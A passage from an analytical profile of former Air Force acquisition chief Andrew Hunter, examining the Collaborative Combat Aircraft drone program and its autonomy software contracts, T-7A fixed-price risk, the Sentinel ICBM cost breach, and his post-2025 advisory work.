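In January 2025, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force's outgoing acquisition chief on NGAS, CCA and his biggest regrets*, Hunter said reference architectures had a second benefit. They gave the government a direct relationship with the companies that make the sensors and other mission equipment, which it had previously dealt with through the main contractor. The government could then see where its money went and how quickly the technology was improving.

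### The companies and the money

In May 2023, according to George Mason University's summary of his remarks, Hunter said the competition had a "heavy focus" on non-traditional companies. Five companies reached the first round: Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Atomics and Anduril. On April 24, 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to complete detailed designs and to build and test aircraft close to the production version.

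Anduril, a company funded by venture capital, was the only newcomer of the two winners. General Atomics had made the Predator drone, which Hunter used in 2015 as an example of adaptable equipment. CSIS thought Anduril's selection mattered beyond this program because investors had grown tired of hearing that the Pentagon wanted to work with start-ups.

The three losing companies could still bid for production, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. In practice, they would have to pay for two or more years of development themselves, while the government covered most of the winners' costs.

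The Air Force also left much of the design to the bidders. Lieutenant General Richard Moore, who oversaw its plans and programs, said the service wanted to ask companies what was possible before writing a requirement. The program skipped the Joint Staff's usual vetting of requirements, which removed one way officials had added features to earlier weapons.

The Air Force involved operators early in the CCA program. Hunter told the 2023 panel that as a young congressional aide, with "stars in my eyes," he had tried to write a law pairing every major program with an operational unit. The attempt failed, but by 2023 the Air Force was doing something similar on some programs. For CCA, it funded an Experimental Operations Unit to work out how squadrons would use the aircraft. Birkey and Penney write in *It's time to fully fund the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft* that early involvement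 allowed operators from Air Combat Command to identify shortcomings in the planned range.

Funding for CCA rose quickly. In September 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as a $5.8 billion program. The fiscal 2025 budget request included $8.9 billion for it over five years, on top of $661 million planned for fiscal 2024. CSIS calculated that spending on CCA in its first two years would exceed the combined spending on six earlier research projects over ten years.

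Hunter presented the Air Force's acquisition programs to Senate appropriators on May 15, 2024, in testimony published as *United States Air Force Acquisition*. The next month, House appropriators praised the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program but proposed cutting about $26 million, or less than 5 percent, from its fiscal 2025 request of $559 million (Montalbano, 2024, *House appropriators want to slightly trim CCA dollars while touting program's success*).

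By July 2024 the Air Force had also picked five companies to work on the autonomy software, according to Albon's (2024) *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*. It kept their names classified at first.

### Hunter on autonomy and "the new thing"

Hunter mostly discussed autonomy as software that the government has to buy, test and keep changing. He told the 2023 panel that development should take months instead of years, which required both the government and the companies to change. Officials would have to give developers a usable statement of need and then a new one within six months, preferably sooner. He said that airworthiness checks should happen while the code is being written and that engineers should automate tests wherever they can.

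Those methods partly meet the 2018 AI report's call for better verification. They can catch faulty code quickly, but engineers can automate tests only for situations they have thought of, and an enemy will look for ones they missed.

*Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 U.S. Air Force slide presentation, describes how people will control CCAs. Operators control older drones directly, but they will "battle manage" CCAs in teams, stating what they want done and monitoring the result. Maintenance crews launch the aircraft, and several kinds of aircraft can give it orders in flight. In an October 2026 test, an F-22 pilot served as a "quarterback" and gave Anduril's aircraft high-level directives in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

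This explains who directs the aircraft but not how much the software may decide about using weapons. Hunter did not address that question in his exit interview with Breaking Defense. He spoke about combining new mission equipment, much of it derived from work on the next crewed fighter, with an aircraft cheap enough to build in large numbers. "Is DoD able to adopt the new thing?" he asked, and answered yes, saying "we've done it."

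When he said this in January 2025, the department had adopted a program with a budget, a schedule and a way of buying, but it had not yet adopted an aircraft, and neither prototype had flown. The program was still an achievement, because military research projects often end without any service agreeing to pay for production. CSIS had argued that the funding answered doubts about whether a service run by pilots was serious about autonomy.

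Hunter shares the credit for this work with others. Skyborg began before his tenure, Kendall had made CCA a priority, and Hunter credited his predecessor with putting much of the continuous competition approach in place. Hunter carried that approach through the first selection and into a funded program.

### Decisions since Hunter left

Both aircraft began flight tests in 2025. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed in California shortly after takeoff, and the company's test flights stopped for about six weeks, until engineers had a software fix. The Air Force still gave both companies production contracts on June 17, 2026, within the fiscal year that officials had targeted during Hunter's tenure.

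The June decision followed a new competition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force asked all five original bidders for proposals and chose the same two. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the program, said everyone had a fair chance and the crash did not affect the decision. That may well be true, but the winners had a large head start from two years of government-funded development.

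The software purchase is more unusual. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes how it works:

- **The pool:** six companies hold six-year contracts (Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI). The Air Force can buy software licenses from any of them during that time.
- **The contest:** Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month phases. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for the first group of aircraft by summer 2027.
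- **The price:** a company receives its full license fee only if its software gives operators a combat capability that meets their needs.

In tests, General Atomics' aircraft has flown mainly with software from RTX's subsidiary Collins, and Anduril's mainly with software from Shield AI. The second pairing is probably the better evidence that the architecture works, because Anduril writes its own autonomy software but still built an aircraft that a rival's software can fly. Anduril's software has also flown on a CCA. In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind had flown CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

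After the Air Force picks its main supplier, the losing companies will have less income from the program and less reason to keep their software current. If they fall behind, the Air Force could depend on one supplier again, even though its standards would technically allow a switch. The six-year pool and a planned series of later competitions are meant to prevent this. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that nine companies have early contracts for a second group of aircraft and that Northrop Grumman has flown a new design, Talon Blue, in the hope of winning later work.

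### Cost, numbers and readiness

The price of each aircraft is classified. Helfrich said the Air Force was meeting its target of about one-third the cost of an F-35. In *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, Mehta and Marrow (2026) used a recent F-35 price of $82.5 million to calculate that a CCA must cost less than $30 million. Outsiders can't check this, and the figure leaves out operating costs. An aircraft at that price is cheap for a fighter, but losing many of them would still be expensive. Nobody outside the program can yet judge whether three are worth more than one F-35, because that depends on how many survive and what they can do.

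During Hunter's tenure, the Air Force's goal was at least 1,000 aircraft, by the late 2030s according to Albon. The June 2026 contracts are part of a plan for just over 150 by the end of the decade. The F-35 factory can produce about 150 jets a year for all its customers, so by 2030 CCA will have added little of the "affordable mass" that officials promised. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying the aircraft, enough for about 36 if each costs $27.5 million and the money covers nothing else.

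The Air Force has responded by raising its target to at least 500 aircraft by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. It would have to add about 350 aircraft in the two or three years after the first 150, and Congress would have to pay for a much faster production rate. Birkey and Penney had already urged the Pentagon to fund the program fully, blaming three decades of underfunding for the state of the fleet.

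Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury, Anduril's aircraft, had left the line at the company's Ohio factory by the end of July 2026, and that General Atomics had started manufacturing. But the Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it plans to choose their main software. The service acknowledges the overlap in its slides with the phrase "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected." Starting production before development ends saves time, but any flaw discovered late may have to be fixed on aircraft already built. Separate software should make some of those fixes easier, though it won't help much if the problem is in the airframe.

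The slides also list obstacles inside the Air Force, including separate training systems and restrictive guidance. They raise the question of whether its culture can adapt, which Hunter could not have settled by writing better contracts.

Both aircraft have fired a missile, Anduril's in July 2026 and General Atomics' in November 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the targets were digital, so the tests showed that the aircraft could launch a missile safely but not that they could find and destroy a real opponent. Both are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, and the Air Force has said it will release only limited details afterward.

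## Air Force acquisition chief: contract risk and cost overruns, and work since 2025

Hunter also inherited programs already under contract. Two of them, a Boeing training jet and a new nuclear missile, had serious problems for quite different reasons.

### The T-7A and fixed-price contracts

Under a fixed-price contract, a company agrees to deliver something for a set amount, so it absorbs any cost overrun and keeps any savings. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee, so taxpayers carry most of the risk. Officials have usually used cost-reimbursement contracts for development, when nobody knows how hard the engineering will be, and fixed-price contracts for production, once the company has built a few units and knows what they cost.

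Boeing took on more risk than that with the T-7A, a jet for training Air Force pilots. When it won the contract in 2018, it agreed to fixed prices for ten production lots (the batches in which the Air Force orders aircraft) before it had finished developing the plane.

Setting prices that far ahead means guessing at inflation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first lot costs 100 to build and sells for 100, and the contract lets the price rise by 2 percent a lot. The tenth lot then sells for about 120. If the company's costs rise by 5 percent a lot, the tenth lot costs about 155 to build, and the company spends about 15 percent more than it earns over all ten lots. Starting with a 10 percent profit margin would not prevent a loss, because costs would still overtake the price by the fifth lot.

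Hunter made much the same point in his January 2025 exit interview with Breaking Defense. He thought ten lots had probably seemed reasonable when Boeing signed, because inflation had been 2 percent or less for about a decade. Prices jumped after the pandemic, and he now considered such a deal "probably too much risk for anyone to take."

There is also a good case for fixed-price contracts, which protect taxpayers and discourage the overpromising that Paul Francis of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) complained about in 2015. A company that has to pay for its own overruns has a reason not to overpromise. Boeing, which could have declined to bid, has lost billions of dollars on fixed-price development contracts. Under cost-reimbursement contracts, taxpayers would have paid much of that.

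Hunter agreed that the contracts had achieved some cost control, but objected that the government had given up "direct control over when a capability was getting delivered." A company losing money on a project has little reason to add engineers or a second shift of testing. The program manager can order and pay for the extra work under a cost-reimbursement contract, but has to negotiate a change under a fixed-price contract, and the company can use the negotiation to recover some of its losses.

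But control over the schedule doesn't guarantee fast delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major weapons programs, which use both kinds of contract, now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The T-7A is one of several programs that could be delayed further, according to Shephard Media's *Additional delays might hit Pentagon’s critical air programmes, GAO warns*.

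Hunter said the Air Force could still sign large fixed-price contracts if it prepared properly for the move from development to production. He added that for some programs it might be right to field the equipment as soon as possible and treat cost as secondary, because the risk of conflict was high.

Tying the price to an inflation index would be a less drastic remedy for long production runs. The government would then cover cost increases caused by general inflation, and the company would still pay for its own mistakes. Indexing would not help much in development, where the main unknown is the design.

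### Sentinel and the Nunn-McCurdy breach

The worst failure of Hunter's tenure was Sentinel, Northrop Grumman's replacement for the Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and planned to keep it for ten years. The missiles sit in 450 silos, and crews control them from 45 underground launch centers through hardened cables. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) counts more than 600 facilities across five states. The Air Force has to replace the whole system while keeping the old missiles ready to launch.

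Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a major program is in breach when its unit cost rises 15 percent over its baseline, and in critical breach when it rises 25 percent, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must end the program unless the under secretary for acquisition certifies that it should continue.

The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach on January 18, 2024, and put the cost increase at 37 percent. By July, a Pentagon review had raised that to 81 percent, with an estimated total of $140.9 billion, which implies that the 2020 estimate was about $78 billion. Neither estimate includes the new nuclear warhead, which the National Nuclear Security Administration expects to cost another $15.9 billion.

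Sentinel's unit cost rose from $118 million to $214 million. Reporters wanted to treat this as the price of one missile, but Hunter corrected them in the *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision*. The figure is the cost of developing and buying the whole system, including the buildings, divided by the number of missiles. Dividing the total cost by the unit cost gives about 660 missiles, well above the 400 that the Air Force keeps deployed.

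Most of the increase came from the ground facilities and the work of converting them, according to the Department of Defense. The Pentagon had approved full development in September 2020, the same month the Air Force awarded a contract that F.E. Warren Air Force Base puts at $13.3 billion. William LaPlante, the under secretary who led the review, said the ground segment's design had not reached the maturity of a preliminary design review when officials made those commitments.

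The Pentagon also blamed an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering and an ICBM industry weakened by lack of work. A fixed-price contract would not have solved these problems, because no company could have made a sensible offer for hundreds of facilities that nobody had properly designed. A company that tried might well have asked the government for more money later.

### Hunter's share of the responsibility

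Hunter was still at CSIS when the Pentagon approved the 2020 estimate. At the July 2024 briefing, he argued that the Air Force had found the problem early. He said the cost growth was all projected and none of it had occurred yet. It had come to light because LaPlante approved a new plan that moved the design and testing of the ground facilities earlier. Under the old plan, the Air Force would presumably have learned the true cost later, after spending more.

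That argument is mostly convincing, and LaPlante's account of 2020 supports it, though LaPlante was also defending decisions he and Hunter had made. It is less convincing on management, because the review found the Air Force's organization inadequate for a program of this size and complexity, and Hunter had been the service's acquisition chief for almost two years when the breach became public.

An earlier warning came in June 2023, when Defense One's *New ICBM Delayed at Least a Year, GAO Says* (2023) reported that the first Sentinels would not be ready for use until at least spring 2030. GAO attributed the delay to staff shortages, slow security clearances and problems with classified computer systems. Hunter's 2018 AI report had recommended reforming security clearances.

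In response, the Air Force set up a committee of its most senior leaders in the fall of 2023 to oversee its nuclear programs. It also appointed a program executive responsible only for ICBMs, though Hunter still called that step recent in July 2024. An earlier appointment could not have corrected the 2020 estimate, but it might have addressed the staffing and engineering problems sooner.

### The decision to continue

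The decision to keep Sentinel was LaPlante's. To certify it, he had to find that:

- the program was essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements
- the new cost estimate was reasonable
- Sentinel was a higher priority than the programs that would lose money to pay for it
- its management could control further cost growth

LaPlante said the review had looked at four or five alternatives, including mobile missiles and keeping Minuteman III until 2070. He said each one cost too much, failed to meet the requirements, or both. The Pentagon did not release a public report on the review at the time, so outsiders could not verify much of this.

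The finding about priorities was the weakest. LaPlante certified that Sentinel mattered more than the programs the Air Force would give up to pay for it, but nobody had yet chosen those programs. General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said the extra costs would fall outside the five-year budget plan and that the service would decide later what to give up.

LaPlante also withdrew the 2020 approval for full development, known as Milestone B, and told the Air Force to restructure the program. The new plan called for smaller, simpler launch facilities and a quicker changeover from Minuteman III. Hunter said the Air Force would still need more communications lines than the existing cables provided, but could install them more cheaply. He expected the new cost and schedule baseline to take 18 to 24 months, with completion between January and July 2026.

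### Sentinel in 2026

The Air Force missed that date. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the Pentagon was close to granting a new approval for development. The new cost figures were not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) gives a cost of at least $141 billion and describes the actual cost as uncertain.

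The design has also changed a good deal since Hunter left. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but in spring 2025 officials decided that building new silos would be more effective than refurbishing the old ones. The service now plans to dig 450 new silos. Hadley (2026) reported in October, in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, that up to 120 could be on land the service would have to buy. Officials argue that new silos will be cheaper than repairing 55-year-old ones, and they may well be right, but the $140.9 billion estimate predates the decision. The Air Force has also only just begun the additional environmental review.

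The planned date of the first flight has changed several times. Officials had planned it for 2026, then told Breaking Defense (2025) that they no longer had a date. GAO's February 2026 report gave March 2028, about four years later than the original plan. By September, the Air Force had stacked an inert missile on a test pad in California and planned the first flight for 2027, according to *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026).

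General Dale White, who now speaks for the Sentinel program, said that GAO's criticism "does not reflect where we are today" (Defense One, 2026). White directs the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs and reports to the deputy secretary (O'Brien, 2026, *Acquisition leaders detail Warfighting Acquisition Strategy at AFA Symposium*). Sentinel therefore has more direct access to the department's leadership than it had under Hunter. The Air Force expects to field the missile in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

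A successful flight in 2027 would support White's view of the missile, but most of the cost growth is in the ground system. According to Air Force Materiel Command, construction of that system has started, with a June 2026 groundbreaking for a utility corridor in western Nebraska. The software is also a risk. GAO reported in February that the Air Force and Northrop Grumman had still not finalized its design or agreed on how to measure its progress.

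The Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it had planned. It launches several of the missiles each year to check that they still work, so it will need enough parts for two more decades of tests. In 2025 GAO found that the service had no plan for managing the risks of the changeover to the replacement missile. The Pentagon accepted all six of GAO's recommendations.

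### The next fighter and its tanker

Hunter's team left two more expensive decisions to the incoming Trump administration. One was whether to build the Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) fighter, the crewed jet whose likely price had strengthened the case for CCA. The other concerned the Next Generation Air-refueling System (NGAS), a tanker with stealthy features that could refuel fighters where enemy defenses would threaten an ordinary tanker.

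Hunter insisted on planning the fighter and the tanker together, telling Breaking Defense that "you can't look at these two things in isolation." A short-range fighter needs a tanker close to the fighting, where the tanker can survive only if it is hard to detect. With a longer-range fighter, the tanker can stay back and be a more ordinary aircraft, but the fighter will probably be larger and cost more.

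The main obstacle was money. An internal review had already found that NGAD's requirements suited the Air Force's needs, and the study of tanker options was nearly complete. But Hunter said the tanker's next steps depended on the fiscal 2026 budget, which the new administration would write. He had experience with such handovers, having worked on Biden's Pentagon transition in late 2020, according to Roosevelt DC. It was reasonable not to commit a new administration to programs of this size in the last weeks of the old one, although waiting delayed them.

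In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build the fighter, called the F-47. The Air Force therefore committed to the fighter before it had chosen a design for a stealthy tanker.

For the near term, the Air Force decided to buy more of Boeing's KC-46 tankers without a competition, Defense One reported. In January, Airbus and possibly Brazil's Embraer were still potential competitors. More KC-46s add refueling capacity, but the plane is a military version of an airliner, so they do not solve the problem of operating near enemy defenses. The Air Force was also considering moving away from fixed prices for the new tankers. Hunter's concerns about the T-7A help explain why, but giving up both fixed prices and competition would leave taxpayers with more of the risk and less bargaining power.

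In the same interview, Hunter said he was the "kind of person who has 1,000 regrets every single day." His main regret was not making decisions more quickly. Whenever something went well, he said, he asked himself why he hadn't done it earlier. The ICBM program executive would be a good example, though he did not mention it.

### Work since January 2025

Hunter left office in January 2025, saying that he might "technically" be retiring but planned to remain active. He runs a consultancy, Pax Per Consortia Strategies, and is a non-resident senior adviser at CSIS.

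Capstone, a Washington firm that analyzes government policy for companies and investors, lists Hunter as a senior adviser. Roosevelt DC does too, although its biography still describes him as the Air Force acquisition chief.

Hunter's biographies at CSIS and Capstone use almost the same words to describe what he offers, including insight into the "growth potential of defense markets." This business language suggests that the intended audience is companies and investors. Neither biography identifies any clients or indicates whether the advisory positions are paid.
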